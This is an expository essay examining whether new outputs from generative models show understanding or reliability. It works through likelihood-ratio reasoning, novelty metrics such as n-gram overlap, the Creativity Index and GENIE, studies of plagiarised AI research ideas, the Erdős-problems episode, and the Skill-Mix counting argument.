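# Do novel outputs show that a generative model understands or can be relied on?

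## What is being asked, and how can an output be evidence?

A generative model is a computer system trained on many examples to produce new text, images or other data that resemble them. In January 2021 the AI company OpenAI introduced one called DALL-E, which makes images from written captions. OpenAI's published samples included pictures for the caption "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". Some showed armchairs that looked like halved avocados, with a cushion where the pit would be.

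Viewers drew large conclusions from pictures like these. In CNN Business' *A radish in a tutu walking a dog?*, Mark Riedl, who studies human-centred AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said of the model that "it understands vegetables, it understands tutus". Mira Murati of OpenAI told Time that DALL-E and a companion system had "a richer understanding of the world". The Next Web's *Here’s how OpenAI’s magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021) said the model could understand space, time and logic. CNN Business also mentioned possible practical uses, such as photo editing and concepts for new furniture. Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021), published on launch day, brought up both intelligence and usefulness, placing the models among efforts to build systems that show "elements of general intelligence" while doing useful tasks.

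Riedl also changed a caption to ask for a shrimp in pajamas flying a kite, expecting the training data to contain little like it. The images were fuzzier and more blob-like than those of the radish.

### How the systems make their outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the chair has the shape of an", it might give "egg" 30%, "avocado" 1% and "Tuesday" almost nothing. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

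$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token in position $i$. The first stage of training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the tokens that really came next in the training text get higher probabilities. Developers then train further. For the models they market as reasoning models, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe, this usually includes practice on worked solutions and rewards for answers that a program can check. Such a model still writes token by token, but its probabilities no longer just mirror the text it started from.

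The first DALL-E made pictures in the same way. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) compressed each image into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, with 8,192 possible values for each token. They then trained a model on 250 million pairs of images and texts to continue a caption with the 1,024 tokens of a fitting picture. There are about $10^{4007}$ possible grids, so an output is very unlikely to match a training image exactly unless the model has memorised it, which makes novelty in this strict sense easy to achieve.

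Many later image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 among them, use diffusion instead. In training, software mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $a_t$ shrinks and $b_t$ grows with the step number $t$, until hardly anything of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats this, typically for some dozens of steps, while the caption steers each estimate. Diffusion has not displaced token prediction altogether. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that went back to it.

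Some critics think the mechanism settles whether such systems understand anything. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) recounts the view of the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" because they repeat word patterns from their training data and pick each word by chance, without regard to meaning. Language models do pick words by chance, but only at the last step, so this doesn't show how the network arrived at the probabilities. A chess master could also toss a coin between two moves after working out that both were strong. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) objects to an assumption behind much of this debate, that an output must come either from genuine reasoning or from recombination in which the novelty is an illusion, since an output such as an avocado armchair could be a recombination and still be new.

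### Two inferences

The first inference goes from an output to understanding. Understanding here means grasping how the parts of a subject connect, so that one can explain, apply and extend them; philosophers dispute what more it takes. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

- U1. The output is new: it does not occur in a stated reference set, such as the training data.
- U2. The output is apt: it makes sense and meets the request.
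- U3. A system that understands the subject would be fairly likely to produce such an output.
- U4. A system that does not understand the subject would be much less likely to produce it.
- U5. Understanding was not very improbable to begin with.
- Conclusion: the system probably understands the subject.

The argument depends mostly on U4, which people rarely state. They assume it readily because it holds so well for human beings. According to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), people almost always have basic understanding before they can produce expert-level work. The same paper proposes that this may not hold for generative models, since developers train them directly to reproduce expert-like outputs. The traditional picture of the artist encourages a similar assumption. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* describes that picture as one person who has the vision, plans the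 work and executes it, and points out that image generators separate these roles. For the armchair, a person wrote the caption, which supplied the idea of crossing an avocado with a chair, and DALL-E supplied the rendering, including the use of the pit as a cushion. A viewer who credits the model with the whole picture therefore gives it somewhat too much credit.

U1 was also open to doubt from the start. In BBC News' *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu*, Riedl observed that a web search for descriptions such as "cartoon daikon" could turn up similar images, which suggested some copying.

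The second inference is from the same output to reliability. A model is reliable here if it succeeds repeatedly, even when conditions change slightly, and its failures are predictable and do limited harm.

- R1. The system produced a new and apt output on one occasion.
- R2. The output came from a capability of the system, and owed little to luck, to selection among many attempts or to human help.
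- R3. The same capability serves for the related work that people want to hand over.
- R4. The system exercises that capability dependably, in the sense just given.
- Conclusion: people can rely on the system for the related work.

Understanding and reliability do not imply each other. A pocket calculator is reliable but, on most views, understands nothing, while a tired surgeon may understand an operation perfectly and still perform it unreliably. People can also gain understanding from an output, as when a mathematician learns a method from a generated proof, but this does not establish whether the model has any understanding.

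DALL-E's own developers gave reasons to doubt R4. OpenAI reported in *DALL·E* (2021) that when a caption included several objects, the model tended to mix up their colours, and that rewording such a caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct images. Ramesh and colleagues asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, and sometimes got both animals in sweaters. CNN Business submitted its own captions and got good images of pandas eating candy floss, but only one of its boat images had a clear "happy birthday" written on the boat.

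### Capability and performance

R2 is about capability, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions. Performance is what it did on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used the term "competence" for what is called capability here. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, to avoid assuming that a machine has knowledge as people do.

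A single success shows that something can happen, but not why it happened or how often it will. For this reason, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) warns against "excessive reliance on single examples". It also notes that a model can do well on a test by exploiting shallow word overlaps, then score no better than chance once the testers remove them.

Failures need the same caution. The best-known example is the trouble language models have had with the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains that the model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which makes the error closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. Sometimes the same model fails and succeeds on the same problem. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model that can run its internal computation for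 more or fewer steps before answering. One test sentence concerned glow sticks in jars, where somebody needed larger jars because something was too big. With few steps, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more steps and the same parameters, it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Someone who saw only the first answer would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

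*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), which uses the avocado chair as its example of a new combination, cautions that an image generator may fail to combine two concepts because the part that processes the caption did not separate them well enough. A tester therefore cannot tell from a bad picture alone which part of the system failed.

Researchers disagree about how generous "suitable conditions" should be. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance, over a range of similar questions $q$ and prompts $p$, stays clearly above a baseline $\tau$:

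$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\left[m(\mathcal{M};q,p)\right]\geq\tau,$$

where $m$ scores the behaviour of model $\mathcal{M}$, and small changes of wording must not spoil the result. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise sets a minimum probability of success, in order to keep stable capability apart from "lucky guesses". On these definitions, the DALL-E of 2021 lacked the capability to draw several objects in the right colours, because rewording the caption so often broke it. On Millière and Rathkopf's definition it might have had the capability and failed to show it. For somebody deciding whether to use the system, the stricter definitions are closer to what matters. For somebody asking what the network has learned, they may miss a good deal.

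### The likelihood ratio

If one output settles so little, it can still count for something, and there is a standard way to say how much. The likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Write $E$ for the output and $U$ for the hypothesis that the system understands:

$$\frac{P(U\mid E)}{P(\text{not }U\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid U)}{P(E\mid \text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}.$$

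The odds after seeing the output equal the prior odds (the odds before seeing it) times the likelihood ratio. Premise U3 is about the ratio's numerator, U4 is about its denominator, and U5 is about the prior odds.

Suppose a system that understands would produce a certain kind of novel output 80% of the time, and one that does not would produce it 40% of the time. Seeing the output then doubles the odds that the system understands, because 0.8/0.4 = 2. Someone who began with even odds should move to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Someone who began at 1 to 9 should move to 2 to 9, about 18%, and still think understanding unlikely. Failure to produce the output would have been evidence against understanding. Its probabilities are 20% and 60%, so even odds would have become 1 to 3.

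If a system that understands would still produce the output 80% of the time, but one without understanding would do so only 4% of the time, the ratio is 20 and even odds become 20 to 1. If the second figure is also 80%, the ratio is 1 and the output is no evidence of understanding. Judging an impressive output therefore requires knowing how probable it would have been without understanding. Nobody looking at the armchairs in 2021 had measured that probability. Experience with human illustrators is a poor substitute for measuring it, because illustrators do not learn from 250 million captioned pictures.

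The outputs shown may have been selected from many more attempts. For each caption in its demonstration, OpenAI generated 512 images, ranked them with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image fits a caption, and showed the best 32. A much weaker system might draw a good avocado armchair only once in a hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good image among 512 is $1-0.99^{512}$, or about 99.4%, so one good armchair picked from such a batch would hardly distinguish the weak system from a strong one. A full panel of 32 good images would be more informative, since at least one in sixteen of the attempts must have succeeded.

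Repeated successes of the same kind add less evidence than they seem to. Two armchairs from one model do not give a combined ratio of 4, because whatever made the first likely, understanding or not, also made the second likely. Fresh evidence has to come from cases where a system without understanding would probably go wrong. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls behaviour a hint, short of conclusive evidence, and recommends trying difficult new cases, changes of wording that should not affect the output, and changes that should. Riedl's shrimp was a small test of the first kind. OpenAI's reworded captions were a test of the second, and the failures lower the odds that the model had grasped what the captions described. They lower the odds less than they otherwise would because a fault in reading the captions could also have caused them.

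## When is a generated output new?

Premise U1 in the argument for understanding is that an output does not occur in a stated reference set. Choosing that set is harder than it looks. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished between an idea being new to the mind that produces it and being new in human history. If a schoolgirl works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the idea is new to her, although people have known it for more than two thousand years.

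For people, the two senses are very different, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what humanity has written. A language model has learned from much of the web, and it is unclear which ideas it should count as having "had" before. If everything in the training data counts, the two senses nearly coincide. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues make this point in *Creative Priming* (2026), and add that historical novelty is "nearly impossible to validate" outside special cases such as open mathematical conjectures. They therefore compare a model's responses only with other responses that models give to the same prompt. Novelty in this sense is easy to measure and fairly easy to increase. When a small trained model put a short hint in front of each request, an average of 22.8 out of 64 responses were new, good and distinct from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods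 that trained the responding model directly. However, a response that is new by this measure can still repeat something already on the web.

Whether an output should be compared with the model's training data or with everything people have already produced depends on the purpose. When testing for understanding, the comparison is with the training data, because an output that is new relative to that data can't be explained by memorisation (reproducing training examples or near copies of them), which is one way to produce a good output without understanding. Somebody who wants a new theorem or a new drug needs one that nobody has produced before.

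### Counting word sequences

The simplest measures detect copied wording. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and a text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the reference text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, illustrate this with letters instead of words, comparing the text "lloyd" with a reference text that contains only "hello" and "world".

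| Length n | Sequences in "lloyd" | Absent from the reference text | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

Longer sequences are more likely to be new, because any sequence that contains a new piece is itself new. In ordinary prose, whoever wrote it, nearly all ten-word sequences are new even though nearly all the single words have appeared before. The percentage of new sequences in a model's output therefore means little until one compares it with the percentage in fresh human writing.

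McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, made that comparison for four early models, using analyses they named RAVEN. Three of the models had learned from Wikipedia articles. Of the two-word sequences they wrote, 2–3% were new, against 6% in human text from the same collection. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. In one model's output, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence. So the models were doing more than copying, although GPT-2, the largest of the four, sometimes reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspected that this happens with text that recurs in the training data. Wikipedia's articles on the yearly Boat Race, for example, share many sentences,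 and all three Wikipedia-trained models reproduced a 100-word sequence that occurs 56 times in the training set.

They also warned that random nonsense would score as highly novel. Some changes to the sampling settings made the models' text more novel, but all of those changes also lowered its estimated quality.

That comparison dates from 2021 and used small models. Merrill and colleagues repeated it with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens. They found the reverse pattern. The largest Pythia model's text was slightly more novel than human text on two-token sequences (8% against 5%) and less novel on ten-token sequences (93% against 98%). Larger models copied more than smaller ones. When the software favoured the most probable tokens more strongly, the novelty of ten-token sequences could fall to about 70%. Many of the copied passages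 were software licences and boilerplate code, which human programmers also paste in without thinking.

Part of the disagreement may come from the human baseline. Merrill and colleagues first tried documents from the Pile that its makers had held back from training, but found that a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training portion. This overlap, called contamination, makes human writing look copied and the model look more original by comparison. Merrill and colleagues switched to posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date. McCoy and colleagues had used held-back text, so duplicates could have made their models look more original on long sequences, though Merrill and colleagues point to the difference in scale.

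The Creativity Index treats a text as a possible patchwork. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, start from what they call L-uniqueness, the share of words in a text $x$ that belong to no matching sequence of length $L$ or more:

$$\mathrm{uniq}(x,L)=\frac{\text{words of }x\text{ in no matched sequence of length}\geq L}{\text{all words of }x}.$$

We can use "lloyd" again, with letters standing in for words. At $L=3$ the sequence "llo" matches and covers three of the five letters, so the L-uniqueness is 2/5. At $L=4$ nothing matches, so the L-uniqueness is 1. The Creativity Index sums the L-uniqueness over a range of lengths, and it is high when the passage can't be rebuilt even from short snippets of existing text. A looser version also counts close paraphrases as matches.

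Lu and colleagues gave language models the opening sentence of a novel, poem or speech and let them continue. They scored the results and human writing on an index that is higher when less of the text matches a reference set of 900 million web documents. The human index was 52.2% higher for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches, an average of 66.2%. Training on human preferences, the step that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, lowered the models' index by 30.1% when only exact matches counted but by 8.9% when paraphrases counted too, so much of the loss was in phrasing. Instructions such as "be bold and creative" made no significant difference.

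These results are also dated, since the models were ChatGPT and its contemporaries. The models were compared with published novelists, popular poets and famous speakers, so the results don't show that models write less originally than most people.

### Measuring content

A paraphrase can have entirely new wording and an entirely old plot. *GENIE* (2026) describes a measure of novelty in content, which scores stories separately for plot, setting, perspective and other features. Starting from the writing prompt, a language model draws up questions, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each question to a feature. Another model answers the questions for the story $d$ and for every story $d'$ in a reference population $D$. The novelty of $d$ on question $q$ is the average difference between its answer and the others,

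$$G(d,q)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d'\in D}\mathrm{dissim}(a_d,a_{d'}),$$

and the score for a feature is the average over its questions. A story can thus score high on setting and low on plot.

To test GENIE, its developers rewrote stories either by changing one feature at a time or by paraphrasing. Changing the plot shifted the GENIE plot score by a standardised effect of 0.71, while paraphrasing shifted GENIE scores by only 0.03 on average. The Creativity Index, computed against the same population of stories, shifted more for a paraphrase (1.29) than for a new plot (0.93), which is a serious weakness in a measure of whether ideas are new. GENIE has a narrower reference set, though. The population in the study was 3,404 stories by 21 models, and a story could stand out among those but still be clichéd by the standards of published fiction.

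*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) measures novelty against a fixed standard, the animals of Earth, instead of a collection of texts. It adapts a 1994 task in which the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to invent a creature from another planet. Most of their creatures resembled familiar animals. In AlienBench, three language models judge ten features of each creature, such as its symmetry, movement and metabolism, as typical of Earth or as a departure. Six legs count as typical because the creature still walks, but rolling counts as a departure. The score is the number of departures out of ten.

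Ten models, including several from the second half of 2026, had average scores between 3.28 and 6.55 over six prompts. On the plainest prompt, a sample of 100 people scored 1.93, and every model scored higher, from 2.16 to 6.88. This reverses the ordering that Lu and colleagues found, but the tests measured different things and drew on very different people. The participants here were paid crowd workers with little reason to write at length, whereas a model can produce pages, and any feature that a description leaves out counts as typical. The prompt also had a large effect. GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model, went from 2.16 to 8.82 when the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth. Its low score on the plain prompt therefore reflected what it tends to write much more than any limit on what it can write.

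Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge a worse problem for premise U1. AlienBench measures how far a creature is from dogs and beetles, which doesn't show how far it is from the training data. Science fiction is full of strange creatures, and a crystalline animal that rolls and feeds on radiation gets the same score whether a model put it together for the first time or took it from a novel in the training data.

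### Do readers find the new phrases creative?

Wording that a measure correctly identifies as new may still be bad. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to read short passages closely and judge whether individual expressions made sense on their own, fitted their context, and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. In the main study, 50 passages came from fiction in the New Yorker and 50 from two models, OLMo and OLMo-2, whose training data anyone can search. The main study and a small follow-up on newer models produced 8,618 judgements of 2,783 expressions.

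The odds that the writers judged an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of n-gram novelty. But even in the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, they judged an expression creative only about 9% of the time. This is partly because creative phrases are rare, and the writers marked an expression as novel in about 7% of all judgements. A quarter of the creative expressions also had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of ordinary phrases and gets its force from the story around it.

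In the human passages, novel wording fitted its context as well as familiar wording did. In the passages by OLMo and OLMo-2, the more novel the wording was, the less well it fitted, and this effect was stronger in OLMo-2, the larger and newer model. One of the phrases that failed was GPT-5's description of a character who "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". In the follow-up, the odds of being judged creative were about half as high for expressions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human ones. That estimate rests on only five passages from each model, and both models are more than a year old. The New Yorker is also a very demanding standard of comparison.

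The result bears on U2, the premise that the output is apt. A system can always produce novel output by choosing less probable words, but in these models aptness declined as novelty rose. The combination of novelty and aptness needs explaining, so a novelty score alone hardly supports the inference that a model understands.

Attempts to judge the combination with software have had mixed results. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 200 short stories, half of them by people and half by five models. The correlation between a story's Creativity Index and its human creativity rating was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The index may still have some value, since Saakyan and colleagues found that it helped predict which of two passages expert writers preferred, though GPT-5's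 counts of novel expressions predicted this slightly better. Tutone and colleagues also had a language model give each story an overall mark for creativity. It gave every AI-written story the top mark and the human stories slightly lower marks, while human raters saw no significant difference. GENIE and AlienBench also use models as judges, but ask them narrower questions, such as whether two answers about a setting agree, which probably leaves less room for a general bias toward machine prose.

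### False novelty

All these measures compare an output with material that researchers can search, but the training data of most leading models is private. An output may therefore look new because it is absent from every public collection, even though it was in the model's training data. Lu and colleagues accept that their scores for closed models may be too high for this reason. For GPT-4, they instead compared its writing with text by other models of similar age, on the assumption that models with similar training share stock phrases. Human novelists still scored 30.3% higher. This comparison measures resemblance to other models, so it cannot show what GPT-4's training data contained. Counting can sometimes avoid this problem. Skill-Mix, for example, is a test that uses so many different combinations of skills that the training text could not contain them all.

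Old ideas in new words are harder to catch than copied sentences. Chenglei Si and colleagues had found that expert reviewers rated model-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and look for the source. Thirteen experts examined 50 AI-written research documents, of which 36 were fresh proposals generated with the earlier study's code and 14 were showcase examples that other researchers had published. The experts scored each document, with 5 meaning that the method matched existing work point for point and 4 that it took a significant part from two or three earlier papers without credit. For 24% of the documents, the earlier papers' authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5. Including cases where those authors could not be reached, the share was 36%.

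One of the showcase proposals was titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its method corresponded step by step to a 2023 paper on estimating a language model's confidence. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the earlier study, who were scoring novelty and feasibility, had not noticed the match.

Automatic checks also did poorly. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise existing papers as new proposals and then tested several detectors on them. Models evidently had more trouble finding the source than recognising it. When a model received both the proposal and its source, it recognised the match about 89% of the time, but when it had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate dropped to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. The commercial service Turnitin and the research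 tool OpenScholar detected none of the 36 proposals they received.

The 24% may be too high, because experts who expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also did not have human-written proposals searched for plagiarism in the same way, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed. A matching method does not prove copying either, since two people can think of the same obvious idea. Still, the study shows that a reviewer's impression of novelty is weak evidence that no one has had the idea before.

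The best-known mistake of this kind concerned the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Fortune, 2025). Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted the post.

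The reference set behind the claim was thus what one man had read. Finding a proof in the literature is much weaker evidence of mathematical ability than producing one, because a system that could not prove the result might well find the paper. Finding existing proofs was still useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), in a section by Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke, reports that 685 of the 1,105 problems on the site were listed as open at the end of that month, and that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems already solved.

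Later work on the same list yielded solutions that appear to be new, and people searched harder for earlier ones before saying so. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system solved that problem in January. A forum member known for tracking down earlier solutions found none, though the write-up notes that one can't be ruled out. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, describe a screening of 700 problems listed as open, in which AI systems and human experts resolved 13. Five of the solutions seemed new, and the other eight problems turned out to have solutions in the literature already. By the end of June 2026, a community register that Jiang and colleagues summarise listed 57 problems with AI results for which nobody had identified comparable earlier work, and 24 for which somebody found such work only afterwards. Some of the listed results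 are partial or unverified, and a problem can change category when an old paper turns up.

A result can also be new while the ideas behind it are partly old. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood observed that the model's paper did not properly reference closely related ideas in the literature. The theorem was new, but a reader who relied on the model's references would have overestimated the originality of its method.

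## Does a new combination show more than copying?

Outsiders can't search the leading models' training data, so *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses a counting argument instead. If a tester draws tasks at random from a large enough set, the training text can't contain an example of every task, so a model that succeeds often enough must have succeeded on some that weren't in its training text.

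### Duelling in three sentences

The test uses 101 skills and 100 topics. The skills are devices of language and reasoning that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that draws attention away from a question) and modus ponens (the inference "if P then Q, and P, therefore Q"). The topics are subjects that people write about only occasionally, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. For each task, a program draws k skills and one topic at random. The model receives a definition and an example of each skill, and must illustrate all of them in at most k − 1 sentences on the topic. It may then improve its answer.

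One task asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for three sentences on duelling that showed metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which argues that what is true of most members of a group is true of a particular member. GPT-4 wrote a speech in which a boastful duellist says that victory in "this dance with steel" is as sure as the fall of a dropped object, claims to be nimble "just like most others of my reputation", and would blame any defeat on "an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy". The answer showed all four skills but was one sentence too long, which GPT-4 corrected when told to check it.

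GPT-4 also graded the answers. An answer earned one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. A task counted as solved if any of a model's three attempts got full marks. GPT-4 solved 36% of the tasks with five skills and 29% of those with six. Yu and colleagues then withheld the point for any skill that the answer mentioned by name, and these rates fell to 24% and 19%. When they also excluded 17 skills common in web text, the rates fell to 12% and 8%. With both changes, GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, solved 4% of the tasks with three skills and none with four or more.

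### The calculation

There are 79,208,745 ways to choose five skills from 101, and with 100 topics that makes about 7.9 billion tasks. The number is large, but it doesn't prove anything yet. RedPajama, an open imitation of a training collection that Yu and colleagues used in place of GPT-4's secret one, has nearly 50 billion sentences, so it has room for every task several times over. What matters is how often the skills turn up together. The paper's test for going beyond the training text is

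$$\alpha_k>\tfrac{3}{2}\,p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the share of tasks with k skills that the model solves, $p_s$ is the average share of short passages that show a given skill, $p_t$ is the average share that concern a given topic, and $L$ is the number of sentences, each of which could begin a passage. Yu and colleagues estimated $p_s$ and $p_t$ by drawing three-sentence passages at random from RedPajama and having GPT-4 judge whether each showed a randomly chosen skill or fitted a randomly chosen topic. With the 17 common skills removed, $p_s$ was at most 0.0144 and $p_t$ at most 0.0022.

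If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the chance that a passage shows five particular skills and concerns a particular topic is $p_s^5\,p_t$. Multiplying by the number of passages gives the expected number of matches for one task:

$$0.0144^5\times 0.0022\times(5\times10^{10})\approx 0.07.$$

At most about 7 tasks in 100 therefore have a matching passage. GPT-4 solved 12 in 100, so even if it solved every task with a match, it also solved some without one. The factor of 3/2 adds a margin, so that a model passes only if more than a third of the tasks it solved had no match in the corpus. For five skills the threshold is about 0.10, and GPT-4's score of 0.12 is just above it. For six skills the threshold is about 0.0015, and GPT-4's score of 0.08 is more than fifty times higher.

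If the assumptions hold, some of GPT-4's correct answers combined skills and topics that had never appeared together in the training text. The calculation doesn't identify those answers, and it doesn't show that the duelling speech was one of them. That speech needed only four skills, and for four skills the calculation allows an average of nearly five matching passages per task.

### Why combinations might improve almost as fast as single skills

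Two members of the Skill-Mix team had already given a theoretical reason to expect new combinations. Their paper, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), starts from scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls predictably as developers enlarge a model and its training data. Some error always remains, because people could have continued the same text in different ways. The rest, called the excess error, roughly halves with each tenfold increase in scale.

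They assume that excess error shows up as wrong answers to simple comprehension questions. A classic example is the question of who feared violence in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". A model that can't tell will also make poor predictions about the text that follows.

Arora and Goyal then picture language as a network connecting passages to skills. Each passage connects to the skills a reader needs to comprehend it, which are drawn at random from all skills. A model's competence at a skill is the share of that skill's passages on which it answers correctly. Because the connections are random, the failures can't be concentrated in a large share of the skills. If the model fails on few passages overall, then for most skills it also fails on few of that skill's passages.

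Suppose one model fails on 20% of passages and a model ten times larger fails on 10%. If we join the passages at random into pairs, the larger model fails somewhere in at most 20% of the pairs. If a single passage needs k skills, a pair of passages needs 2k, which we can treat as k random pairs of skills. The same mathematics that guarantees the smaller model a certain competence at single skills therefore guarantees the larger model that competence at pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase in size extends the guarantee to sets of four.

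Competence at pairs of skills thus lags behind competence at single skills by only one tenfold step, although there are vastly more pairs. With 1,000 skills there are about 41 billion sets of four, and with tens of thousands of skills there are far more sets of four than there are passages in any corpus. A model that is competent at even a tenth of those sets must be competent at some that were not in its training data.

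The theory assumes that error on new text falls as the scaling laws predict, so it can't explain how a network generalises. It also treats comprehension as answering questions correctly, and a critic who thinks understanding takes more than that has no reason to agree. And it concerns reading, whereas Skill-Mix tests writing. The Skill-Mix results fit the theory's prediction that larger models combine more skills, but the novelty claim depends on the separate count.

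### How secure is the count?

Multiplying the frequencies is correct only if the skills occur independently. In real writing they tend to occur together. A boastful speech, for example, is likely to contain both metaphor and self-serving bias. Yu and colleagues checked independence for pairs of skills but not for larger sets, which would have required too much computation. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), which reused the test for pairs of skills, kept only the literary and rhetorical ones, noting that logical and rhetorical skills overlap heavily. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) finds independent scores inadequate for judging combinations because skills overlap.

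The size of GPT-4's training data is also uncertain. RedPajama has 1.2 trillion tokens. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) assumed 2 trillion, which raises the share of five-skill tasks with a match from 7% to 11%. In a talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) put the training data at "about 10 trillion", presumably meaning tokens. A smaller problem is that the skill frequencies come from three-sentence passages, while answers could have four sentences for five skills and five for six. Longer passages have room for more skills.

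Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption | Threshold for five skills | Threshold for six skills |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.10 | 0.0015 |
| Training data of 2 trillion tokens | 0.17 | 0.0025 |
| Training data of 10 trillion tokens | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| Each further skill twice as likely once one is present | 1.6 | 0.047 |
| Passages as long as the answers, with frequencies rising in proportion | 0.57 | 0.053 |
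| *GPT-4's success rate* | *0.12* | *0.08* |

The five-skill claim fails under every change. The six-skill claim holds under any single change but fails when any two of the three larger ones are combined. Failing the test wouldn't show that GPT-4 copied, because the formula assumes the worst case, in which every matching passage fits a different task and GPT-4 solved every task with a match. A future tester could easily restore the margin by adding skills, since each extra skill divides the published threshold by about 70.

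GPT-4's own rates are also uncertain. It attempted 100 tasks for each number of skills, and the strictest scores seem to come from only the tasks that happened to contain no common skill. We would expect about 39 such tasks with five skills and 32 with six, so GPT-4 would have solved about five of the five-skill tasks and three of the six-skill tasks. One success fewer would have brought the five-skill rate down to the threshold. The six-skill threshold is low enough that one genuine success in 32 would exceed it.

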